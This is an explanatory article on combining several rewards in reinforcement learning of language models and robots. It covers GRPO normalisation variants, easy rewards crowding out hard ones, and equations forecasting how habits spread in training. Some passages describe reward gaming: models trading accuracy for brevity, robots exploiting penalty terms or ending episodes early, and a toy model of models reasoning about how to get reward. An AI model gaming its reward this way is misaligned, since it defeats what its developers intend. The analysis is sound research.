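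Dividing a reward by a small spread also amplifies its noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language models as agents, proves that when GRPO normalises a noisy reward, the squared error of the gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward's variance. If the noise stays the same, a spread ten times smaller therefore makes this bound a hundred times larger. The proof covers a single reward, but GDPO and MO-GRPO divide every term by its spread in the same way, so a term that barely distinguishes the rollouts can contribute mostly noise.

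*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tool calling. The length reward ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 for answers that earned some credit for accuracy. When all four rollouts earned some credit, the format reward was the same for all of them and had no effect, while GDPO scaled up the small differences in length reward to a standard deviation of 1. In effect, GDPO multiplies each raw reward by its weight divided by its standard deviation on that prompt. The researchers add that this matters less for pass-or-fail rewards, because their standard deviation in a group of four, when it isn't zero, is always 0.50 or 0.58.

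A reward's spread does not show how much influence it should have. Ichihara and colleagues also ran a test in which a model repeatedly chose among 50 options and received three rewards with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO gave the noisiest reward the greatest effective weight, even though nearly all of its spread was random, and learned the other two slowly or not at all. Normalising helped because the reward with the widest spread carried the least information. When a length reward is confined to a narrow range, however, normalising may enlarge unimportant differences.

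### Changing the size of the step

Two other repairs leave the balance between terms as GRPO set it and change only the number by which it divides. In DVAO (Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization), Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, first normalise each term and then combine the results with weights proportional to wₖσₖ. The σ that they divide by in the first step and the σ that they multiply by in the second cancel out, which leaves

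advantage = (R − mean(R)) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + … + wₙσₙ)

The numerator of this fraction is the same as in GRPO, so within any one prompt every term keeps the effective weight it has under GRPO, although Jiang's group, from Alibaba Cloud, describe the method as adapting the balance between objectives to their variance. The new denominator changes only how far the model moves in response to that prompt. It is never smaller than the spread of the total, so the steps are at most as large as GRPO's.

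*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the numerator unchanged. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, including each term's covariance with itself, so the terms that vary most account for most of it. In an illustration with three rewards, one alone accounts for 91% of the sum. Hu and colleagues replace every covariance with a correlation, which does not depend on scale, and divide by the square root of the sum of the correlations. They state that the direction of the update within a prompt is the same as in GRPO.

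The rules give quite different advantages when applied to the two earlier groups of rollouts, one mixed and one all wrong. The GDPO values are from before its batch step.

| Rule | B: right, 400 tokens, mixed group | D: wrong, 100 tokens, mixed group | D: wrong, 100 tokens, all-wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.12 | −0.83 | +1.45 |
| GRPO without the division | +0.52 | −0.39 | +0.11 |
| GDPO, weights 1 and 0.3 | +1.09 | −0.56 | +0.44 |
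| MO-GRPO, equal coefficients | +1.29 | +0.45 | +1.45 |
| DVAO | +0.90 | −0.67 | +1.45 |
| CorrGRPO | +0.51 | −0.38 | +0.11 |

GDPO restores the effect of the weight in the all-wrong group. Cutting the weight on brevity from 0.3 to 0.03 lowers D's advantage there from 0.44 to 0.04, whereas under GRPO it stays at 1.45. This fix depends on the rest of the batch. If correctness were constant on nearly every prompt, the batch step would divide by a small number and enlarge the brevity term again. DVAO does not fix the problem, because brevity is the only term that varies and the denominator shrinks along with it. CorrGRPO avoids the problem because a single varying term gives a denominator of 1, however narrow its spread.

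DVAO and CorrGRPO also handle conflicts between terms in opposite ways. Suppose two terms each have a weight and a spread of 1. If their correlation is −0.9, a gain on one usually comes with a loss on the other, and the total has a spread of only 0.45. GRPO divides by 0.45, which magnifies the small differences that remain. Jiang and colleagues regard such large advantages as a source of instability, and DVAO divides by 2 instead. CorrGRPO divides by 0.45, as GRPO does, because Hu and colleagues see a benefit in letting the step size depend on how the rewards are related.

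Both teams report better results than with GRPO. Hu's group trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards, for qualities such as running without errors, passing all tests and running fast. Averaged over four benchmarks, models trained with CorrGRPO solved between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than those trained with GRPO. The group also trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data. On a score that combines usefulness and security, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 60% with GRPO and 90% with CorrGRPO, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.3% with GRPO and 79.6% with CorrGRPO.

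*DVAO* reports that its method gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model an average accuracy of 42.2% on mathematics with a length limit, compared with 39.0% when GRPO normalised the sum of the two rewards. The share of answers within the limit rose from 96.4% to 99.9%. In tool calling, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% accuracy with DVAO and 51.0% with the summed rewards. DVAO keeps the balance between the terms within each prompt, so these gains suggest that part of the trouble with multiple rewards comes from how much each prompt counts.

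### Terms that overlap

Normalising each term does not balance the rewards if several terms measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a designer gives clarity, readability and accuracy equal weight, but the clarity and readability scores always rise and fall together. After normalisation, the sum includes the same quantity twice, which gives that quantity twice the influence of accuracy.

Such overlaps are common, often because designers give the minor rewards only when an answer is correct. In the tool-calling experiment by Olaleye's group, a rollout that got no credit for accuracy also got none for format, length or structure. They calculated that, with each reward normalised over the batch, correlations between rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of the combined signal with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

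Bai and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan tackle overlap with RDPO (Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization), which processes the rewards in two stages. The first deals with groups in which one rollout stands out. If only one of 16 rollouts earns a pass-or-fail reward, ordinary normalisation gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26, so that rollout supplies half of the total signal. RDPO sorts the scores, compresses the gaps between neighbouring ones with a logarithm, and maps the resulting positions onto a normal distribution.

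The second stage is whitening, which turns correlated quantities into uncorrelated ones. RDPO keeps a running estimate Σ of how the normalised terms vary together, multiplies each rollout's vector of scores by Σ^(−1/2), and adds up the results with equal weights. It does this separately for each type of task, because tasks such as mathematics and creative writing use different sets of rewards.

A small model trained with RDPO scored 83.6% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 78.6% with GDPO and 76.5% with GRPO. Training with either stage of RDPO alone gave more than 81%. On a creative writing benchmark, however, RDPO lowered the model's score from 30.1 to 21.5, while GDPO lowered it to 24.0 and GRPO to 26.1. Bai's group then trained LongCat-Flash, Meituan's large language model, with RDPO and with GRPO. RDPO raised its creative writing score from 70.6% to 89.0%,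 and GRPO raised it to 82.5%. The results on reasoning and coding were mixed, and the large experiment did not include GDPO.

Olaleye and colleagues combined whitening with unequal weights and discovered that it can turn a reward into a penalty. For two terms with weights a and b, where a is the larger, the lighter term gets a negative effective weight whenever their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

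With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, whitening turns these weights into 2.94 and −2.01. The second weight turns negative because whitening is meant to isolate what the lighter term measures apart from the heavier one, and when the two nearly coincide, it does this by subtracting one from the other.

This happened when the researchers trained a model on school mathematics with rewards for correct answers and for following a prescribed format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. The model learned to write correct answers in the wrong format because these had received the largest advantages. The reversal cannot occur with two equally weighted terms, which protects RDPO on its tasks with only two rewards. The researchers recommend merging two terms that measure the same thing, which avoids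 the problem.

Their own variant of whitening, WAS-PO, did not improve results on new problems. With three tool-calling rewards, it earned 3.8% more training reward than GDPO and was ahead in all seven repetitions, but its accuracy score on held-out examples was 0.438, compared with 0.446 for GDPO. With four rewards, it was about 0.03 behind.

### What should a designer normalise?

The disagreement between these papers is partly about what a weight means. If a weight of 0.3 means that one point of brevity is worth 0.3 points of correctness, the designer wants the model to maximise the weighted sum of the average raw rewards. Olaleye and colleagues observe that adding the rewards first is the faithful choice under this reading, and that correlations need no correction. DVAO and CorrGRPO also fit this reading, because they keep the weighted sum and adjust only the size of the steps.

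Liu and colleagues treat a weight as a share of influence over training, and they think normalising each reward separately makes the weights meaningful. Bai and colleagues go further and judge methods by how equally the rewards influence training. The best argument for this view is that a reward model's score shares no unit with the other terms, so a weight chosen for the raw scores would partly reflect how the network happened to scale its outputs.

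Whitening follows a third reading, in which a weight applies to what a term measures beyond the others. This suits a designer who has accidentally added overlapping scores, but it is a poor fit when a minor reward is meant to rise with the main one, as the format reward was in the mathematics experiment.

Experiments have not settled which method works best. Several groups have compared GDPO with GRPO on the summed rewards:

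| Study | Task | Terms | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5B model | 2 | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5B model | 2 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| | | 3 | 0.397 | 0.446 |
| | | 4 | 0.519 | 0.516 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 0.5B model | 7 | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | Coding, 7B model | 7 | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool calling, 7B model | 2 | 58.4% | 60.1% |
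| | Mathematics, 4B model | 2 | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| | Mathematics, 8B model | 2 | 46.3% | 14.7% |

The numbers measure accuracy on test problems, and Olaleye's group used a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. B stands for billions of parameters. In most rows, GDPO makes little difference or gains a couple of points. Its largest gain, with three terms, is less certain than it looks because GRPO's results varied widely between repetitions.

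In mathematics, by contrast, GDPO left both of Jiang's models less accurate than before training, although almost all their answers met the length limit. Liu and colleagues had found GDPO generally more accurate than GRPO on a similar task. Separate normalisation alone cannot explain the collapse, because when Jiang's group used it without GDPO's batch step, the smaller model reached 38.8% accuracy. The batch step, or some other detail of those runs, seems to have contributed. Yet in Liu's tool-calling experiments, leaving out the batch step sometimes made training fail.

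A designer can also set the scale once, before training, instead of normalising each group. Ichihara's group estimated the mean and standard deviation of each translation reward on older data and kept them fixed. The readability score no longer dominated, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They infer that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within every group. Fixed scales do not magnify small differences between rollouts, and they keep a point worth the same on every prompt. But the rewards had different statistics on other data, which made learning unstable, and spreads also change as the model improves. A term that nearly every rollout earns still loses its influence, because a fixed scale cannot create differences between rollouts with the same score.

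## Why does the easiest reward win first, and does lowering its weight help?

Early in training, nearly all of the signal comes from reward terms that some rollouts already earn. A model therefore tends to learn them one after another, starting with the easiest, even if the designer rewards all of the terms from the first step.

### Why a rare success teaches so little

When a reward term is pass-or-fail, GRPO gets a training signal from it only in groups of rollouts that contain both a pass and a failure. With 16 rollouts per group, 99.7% of groups contain both if each rollout passes with probability 0.3. That falls to 15% if the probability is 0.01, and to 1.6% if it is 0.001.

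The average update to the model also shrinks when success is rare. Suppose one adjustable number in the network controls p, the probability that a rollout succeeds, through the logistic function. Without normalisation, the average update to that number is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of the rollouts succeed and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in large groups the average update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead. This narrows the gap from 25-fold to fivefold.

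Success is often this rare in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a standard set of mathematics problems. The model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems, with 32 attempts at each.

### How progress on one task can hold back another

If the two tasks were independent, a weak signal would only delay the harder one. But they usually share a network, and *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how learning the faster task can then make performance on the slower one worse.

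Their smallest example has two signals and two buttons. Button 1 is right for signal 1 and button 2 for signal 2. The policy has one parameter for each signal and a shared one that sets its general leaning towards button 1, so practice on one signal moves the shared parameter in the wrong direction for the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the two success rates, and let g = J(1 − J) for each. With equal weights, the first success rate changes at a speed of

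2g₁² − g₁g₂

and the second at 2g₂² − g₁g₂. If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.4, the speeds are −0.005 and +0.094. The policy gets better at the second task and worse at the first. Following the equations further, J₁ falls to just under 8% and starts to recover only when J₂ has passed 80%. Schaul and colleagues call such a region winner-take-all. They calculate that when both success rates start near zero, the chance of starting in one is over 50%.

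Once the policy has mastered the second task, the interference fades, but progress on the first is slow because its success rate is low. At 1%, the success rate rises more than 600 times more slowly than it would at 50%. In larger versions with eight tasks, most runs learned the last few tasks one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last.

The equations also suggest that lowering the second task's weight helps the first task, but the harder the first task is, the lower that weight has to be. If the second task has a weight of w and the first keeps a weight of 1, the first improves only while w is below 2g₁/g₂. With J₂ at 0.4, w must be below 0.75 if the first task succeeds 10% of the time, and below about 0.08 if it succeeds 1% of the time.

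The plateaus occur only when tasks interfere with each other and the policy learns from its own attempts. They disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each task its own parameters. They also disappeared when the policy was trained directly on the right answers, because the update is then strongest where the policy does worst. Schaul and colleagues caution that many complex reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus. To check for the problem, they suggest watching whether one component stalls while others improve, and then training a separate network for each component on the same fixed data.

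Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, with problems in place of reward terms. They trained a model on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but its performance levelled off below what it reached when trained on the hard ones alone. In a test with only two problems, progress on the hard one stalled when an unrelated easy one was added. An entropy bonus did not help, because the model's outputs grew more random without reaching correct answers. Giving the model the opening of a human-written solution did help, because it could then solve some hard problems and earn reward. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that most of the training signal comes from problems the model can already solve, and that the probability it assigns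 to correct solutions to other problems falls.

A length reward can block a correctness reward more directly, by changing what the model tries. Suppose 2% of long attempts at a hard problem succeed and no short attempt does. If the model makes 16 attempts at a time and 90% of attempts are long, about one group in four contains a correct answer. If the share of long attempts falls to 5%, only about one in sixty does.

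### Correct answers in at most 4,000 tokens

An easy reward dominated in a mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues. They trained three models for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and two pass-or-fail rewards of equal weight. One reward gave 1 for a correct final answer, and the other gave 1 for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, right or wrong.

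Under both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, was earning the length reward almost every time within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO. Under GRPO, it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps, when the longest answers in each batch also started to grow.

After training, the loss of accuracy showed up mainly on AIME, a difficult American school competition on which the untrained models had usually exceeded the limit:

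| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% |

On four other mathematics tests, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. The models could already solve many problems, so correct answers were not rare overall. The two rewards more likely differ because a single habit, writing less, earns the length reward on every problem, while each unsolved problem may need a different idea.

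Liu and colleagues attribute the result to this gap in difficulty. The gap explains why the model learned the length reward first, but the summed reward also favoured short answers. On AIME, the untrained 7B model would earn an average of 0.554 for correctness and 0.144 for length, a total of 0.70. After GRPO training it would earn 0.502 and 0.979, a total of 1.48. The trained model has the higher total at any length weight above about 0.06, so even a perfect training method would have ranked it above the original.

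### Lowering the weight on length

Liu and colleagues then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7B model with four different weights on length. These are the results on AIME, with the share of over-long answers in brackets:

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) |
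| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |

Halving the weight hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 slightly reduced the violations. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, which was small compared with the 85.6% of answers that were too long before training. Accuracy under GRPO rose by about a point with each cut, which suggests the weight had some effect, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one-point differences are unreliable.

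The flat response is less surprising given the totals above, since all four weights are well over 0.06. The response is also weak under GRPO because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which cancels the weight on length when every answer in the group is wrong.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A conditioned reward applies only if another, more important reward has reached a threshold. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, an answer of at most 4,000 tokens received the length reward only if it was also correct.

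If a group has one right answer of 6,000 tokens and 15 wrong answers within the limit, the original rewards with equal weights give every rollout a total of 1. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the right answer. The conditioned reward lowers the wrong answers' totals to 0 and leaves the right answer's at 1, so GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of +3.87. It also gives every rollout a total of 0 in a group with no right answers, so training no longer reinforces the shortest wrong answer.

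The early fall in correctness became much smaller, and accuracy on AIME improved. So did the share of over-long answers, in the wrong direction:

| Weight on conditioned length | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

At equal weights under GDPO, conditioning raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model was then more accurate than before training, when it scored 55.4% and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its answers. Across all five tests, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 4.9%.

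Under this rule, a wrong answer earns nothing whatever its length, so nothing discourages the model from continuing to write on a problem it can't solve. Conditioning helps training, but it also changes the original goal, because the length of a wrong answer no longer matters. This suits a developer who cares about accuracy first. It may not suit a company that pays for every token, because a long wrong answer is the worst result for that company.

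Liu and colleagues report that changing the weight had more predictable effects once they conditioned the length reward. Under GRPO, over-long answers increased steadily as the weight fell, but under GDPO, nearly all of the increase on AIME came with the first cut, from 1 to 0.75, and accuracy did not improve at any lower weight. Conditioning stops the easy reward from competing on problems where the model never succeeds, but it can't produce a first success there.

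### Changing the weights during training

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the weights at every step. It computes each term's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean, and weights each term by its share of their sum. For a pass-or-fail term that a fraction p of rollouts pass, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). A term that 99% of rollouts pass has a coefficient of 0.1, and one that 10% pass has a coefficient of 3, so with only these two terms, the harder one gets about 97% of the weight. Under GRPO the weights multiply the raw rewards, and under GDPO they multiply the normalised ones.

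The method addresses a problem that arises once a reward term is nearly saturated. In one four-rollout example from the paper, the first term is close to its maximum and varies only by chance, while a single rollout has just begun to earn the second. The random differences cancel out that rollout's gain, so GRPO gives it an advantage of zero and gives another rollout +1.63. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) reports a similar problem in robotics. Training with a comparison method stalled at the third of four stages for about 3,000 iterations because large rewards from earlier stages outweighed the small first rewards of the fourth. Adjusting the stage rewards during training avoided this.

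He et al. tested SAW on the tool-calling task from the GDPO experiments, which rewards correctness and format. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward began to rise rapidly only around then, even though format might seem easier to learn. The untrained model rarely produced the required format, and the correctness reward's range was six times as wide as the format reward's. How soon a model learns to earn a reward depends on what it can already do and how large the reward is, so a designer can't reliably predict the order from the task description.

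| Model and task | Score | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool calling | Accuracy | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | Points out of 20 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The gains are small but consistent, and SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step. A method that sets the weights from gradients added 159% to 189% and did no better overall. All of these experiments used two rewards, so it is still unclear how SAW behaves with more.

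The formula can also give too little weight to rare but serious failures. If 99% of answers are safe, it shifts weight from the safety term to other terms because the safety objective is almost met, although the remaining 1% may be what the designer cares about most. At the other extreme, a term that no rollout earns gets no weight because its standard deviation is zero. Adding a constant to the reward also changes the coefficient, which He and colleagues list as a limitation.

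Agents struggle to earn rewards that start only after long effort, even when the objectives are not combined in a plain weighted sum. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, built a simulated city in which an agent divides resources among competing demands. In one problem, an objective gives no reward until the agent has produced more than five units. The agents often produced a few units and stopped, which used up resources and earned nothing. When one objective was sparse and the others were not, the agent failed to reach the sparse objective's highest values. In another problem, it settled into local optima, policies that no small change improves. These agents trained on a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule. Under a weighted sum, lowering the weights on the other objectives would not encourage the agent to produce the first few units either, because those units earn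 exactly zero reward.

### The robot that stands still

Engineers who train walking robots usually reward the robot for moving at the right speed and subtract penalties for effort and jerky motion. Suppose standing still earns 0, clumsy stepping earns 0.1 for speed and loses 0.3 for effort, and good walking earns 1 and loses 0.4. Good walking has the highest total, 0.6. But a robot that can't walk yet starts with clumsy stepping, which totals −0.2. That is less than it gets for standing still, so it learns to stand still.

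Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, met this problem with the four-legged robot ANYmal. Low penalties on joint torque and speed produced unnatural movements, and high ones produced a robot that stood still. No fixed weight was satisfactory, so they used a curriculum, a planned change in the training conditions. They multiplied every penalty by a factor that started at 0.3 and left the task terms at full strength. After each iteration they raised the factor to the power 0.997, which brings it to about 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.77 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. In the example above, a factor of 0.3 changes the result of clumsy stepping from −0.2 to +0.01, making it slightly better than standing. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same failure in another four-legged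 robot and a similar remedy, in which the penalties rise from zero.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, measured how much such a curriculum helps. Their total reward is (1 − w) times the task reward plus w times the reward for smooth, efficient behaviour. In the first stage, w is zero. When the task reward stops improving, w rises gradually to its target, and the learner recalculates the rewards of its stored experience using the new w. On four simulated robot-arm tasks with a target of 0.25, the average success rate was 62.1% when training used the full reward from the start and 97.6% with the curriculum. For a mobile robot, the curriculum raised the average success rate from 52.4% to 65.8%.

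The average total reward on the arm tasks also rose, from 0.282 to 0.349. The better behaviour had already scored higher, so the weights were adequate, but ordinary training had failed to find that behaviour. In the AIME result on short answers, by contrast, the less accurate model received the higher total reward. The curriculum lowered the total reward in some other environments, mostly ones where the robot earned little for the task and, when trained on the full reward, had exploited the behavioural terms. At higher target weights, success rates fell even with the curriculum.

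*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, found that the benefit came mainly from the network trained in the first stage, and that discarding the stored experience made little difference. The 2026 paper describes reusing that experience as critical for stability. The earlier paper also left out a collision penalty because it mainly discouraged the robot from exploring and did not improve the final policies.

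Sometimes simpler measures are enough. In *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021), a heavy energy penalty made most rewards negative, so the robot learned to end each episode early, which reduced its total losses. Cutting the penalty's weight from 0.37 to 0.037 kept the reward positive. A robot that stands still may also start to walk later in training. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), one stood still at around epoch 500 and later moved forward, using slightly more energy.

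Learning the main task first does not always protect it. Like a robot entering the second stage, the models that Liu and colleagues trained could already solve hard mathematics problems when the length reward was added, but their correctness still fell. However, the length reward was applied at full strength from the first step, unlike the robots' penalties.

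## How does a behaviour with a small reward advantage take over during training?

A model has many habits that the reward terms don't cover, such as formatting every answer as a list or trying algebra before geometry. GRPO reinforces whole rollouts, so a habit becomes more common if the rollouts that contain it tend to score slightly higher, whatever the reason. Equations from population biology describe this kind of growth.

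### Selection in a population

Suppose a share p of a bacterial population carries a mutation, and carriers multiply faster than the other bacteria by a rate s. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of competition between types, the share grows at a speed of

dp/dt = sp(1 − p)

The mutation's share, p, grows slowly at first, because few bacteria carry the mutation, and slowly again at the end, because few competitors remain. The log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), are easier to follow because they grow at a constant rate, dL/dt = s. They are −4.6 at a share of 1%, 0 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. If s is 0.025 per generation, the mutation takes 184 generations to get from 1% to 50% and another 184 to reach 99%.

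The same result follows from the Price equation, a more general rule that does not depend on genes. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), for example, uses it to study cultural change. In the continuous-time form that appears in *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle* (2026), it reads

change in the average trait = Cov(trait, fitness) + average change within individuals

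The covariance measures selection, the growth that comes from carriers reproducing faster than the rest. The second part, transmission, covers changes in individuals that have other causes. If carriers have a trait value of 1 and other bacteria have 0, the average trait is p and the covariance is sp(1 − p). If no bacterium changes type, transmission is zero and the replicator equation remains.

Training resembles natural selection, with rollouts in place of organisms and the advantage in place of fitness. Biologists also treat selection as a learning process. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), for example, use computational learning theory to study how efficient selection is in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*.

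### From organisms to rollouts

The AI developer Reflection used this approach while training Beam, its first open-weight language model. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training changes a behaviour's log-weight by

Δθ = κη · p · Ā

The log-weight θ measures how strongly the model favours the behaviour. The ratio of two behaviours' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their log-weights. The prevalence p is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, Ā is the mean advantage of those rollouts, and κη is a single constant for how fast the model learns under the training recipe.

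Now let g be the behaviour's selective advantage. This is the gap between the average reward of rollouts with the behaviour and that of the alternatives, in units of the standard deviation within a group. Rollouts with the behaviour lie g(1 − p) above the group mean, and the others lie gp below it. Multiplying each figure by the share of rollouts it applies to shows that the behaviour gains κηgp(1 − p) in log-weight while the alternatives lose the same amount. The log-odds change by the difference between the two:

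dL/dt = 2κηgp(1 − p)

Here t is the number of batches. The behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative. If g is close to zero, Reflection predicts that the behaviour will stay at its original prevalence.

The biological rule dL/dt = s lacks the factor p(1 − p), which also slows learning from rare successes. A bacterium divides at the same rate however rare its type is, but a rare behaviour appears in few rollouts. During training, log-odds therefore grow about 25 times faster at a prevalence of 50% than at 1%, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. Prevalence itself grows more than 600 times faster, as in the two-button example by Schaul and colleagues.

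The table is for a habit that starts in 1% of rollouts, with κη = 0.1 and g = 0.5. The second column uses Reflection's equation. The third assumes a takeover at a constant speed of 0.025 per batch, which is what the equation gives at a prevalence of 50%.

| Prevalence | Batches, Reflection's equation | Batches, constant growth in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 514 | 28 |
| 5% | 833 | 66 |
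| 10% | 949 | 96 |
| 50% | 1,082 | 184 |
| 90% | 1,215 | 272 |
| 99% | 2,164 | 368 |

A developer who read 100 answers after 500 batches would find about two with the habit and might well ignore them. After 1,200 batches, nearly 90 out of 100 would have it, even though the reward and the training method had not changed.

A head start therefore matters a lot. A second habit with only a quarter of the advantage (g = 0.125) that started at 5% of rollouts would reach half of them after about 990 batches, sooner than the stronger habit that started at 1%. If the log-odds grew at a constant rate, the stronger habit would reach half first, in 184 batches compared with 471 for the weaker one.

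Because g depends on the spread of rewards within a group, a tiny difference in reward can also become a large selective advantage. Suppose a cheerful opening sentence raises an answer's score by 0.02. While some answers are right and others wrong, the total reward might have a spread of 0.5, which makes g 0.04. When the model gets nearly every answer right, the spread might fall to 0.05. The same 0.02 then gives a g of 0.4, and the habit grows ten times as fast.

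If the cheerful opening is the only difference between the rollouts, the size of the bonus cancels out, as the weight on brevity did when every answer was wrong. The habit then acts like a lone pass-or-fail term, and its log-odds grow only five times as fast when it appears in 50% of rollouts as when it appears in 1%. The 25-fold gap applies when most of the spread in reward comes from something else.

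### Predicting the outcome before training starts

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before they apply reinforcement learning. Reflection found that the fine-tuned model already shows which behaviours matter for alignment (how well the model follows its developers' intentions), but that how common they are can change dramatically later. The team measured p and g before reinforcement learning, using a few dozen scored groups of rollouts. It fitted κη on one completed run and reused it for all the others.

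The largest test concerned reward terms rather than behaviours. If R is the average score on a term and σ is its spread within a group, the prediction is

dR/dt = κησ

The reward rises quickly while rollouts still differ and slows as they become alike. The Price equation gives the same form, because the covariance between a reward and its normalised advantage is σ, the standard deviation of the reward across rollouts. The pass@k ceiling, used for comparison, is the score a model would get if only the best of k attempts counted. It measures how much the model could improve, but not how fast it will.

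Across 318 runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the ceiling alone. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a straight-line fit, the predictions account for about 62% of the variation in actual gains and the ceiling for about 21%. That is a good result for a formula with one constant taken from one run. However, the correlation shows only that larger predicted gains tended to go with larger actual gains, so the predictions could still be consistently too high or too low.

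The test is weaker evidence for the long, slow start in the takeover table. If the reward is pass-or-fail, passing can be treated as the behaviour, which allows the two equations to be compared. At a pass rate of 50%, the reward equation predicts a rise twice as fast as the behaviour equation predicts, and at 1%, about 50 times as fast. The equations cannot both be accurate when successes are rare, and the 318 runs tested only the reward equation.

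With the same κη, the behaviour equation correctly predicted whether misbehaviours that a grader could detect would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The report plots the observed rates of these misbehaviours against a predicted band, but gives no overall score like the one for rewards. The team used the forecasts to design filters and reward changes that targeted problems such as heavy reliance on templates and unnecessary markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold text and bullet points). A developer who measures g under a proposed reward in this way can learn whether it favours a bad habit before paying for a full training run.

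The equation also implies that a model must already show a desirable behaviour some of the time before reinforcement learning can make it more common. Beam rarely declined to answer when it didn't know, so the team first fine-tuned it on examples, 66% of which declined to answer while the rest answered correctly. For reinforcement learning, the team then discarded questions on which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward. The model can learn to decline from a question only if some of its responses decline and others are wrong.

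These forecasts are limited because g may change. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, allows for this in a toy model. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on task-specific skills. Both groups can improve during training, so a habit of thinking about reward may lose its advantage before it becomes common. If g in the earlier example fell steadily from 0.5 to zero over 500 batches, the habit would stop growing at a prevalence of about 1.3%.

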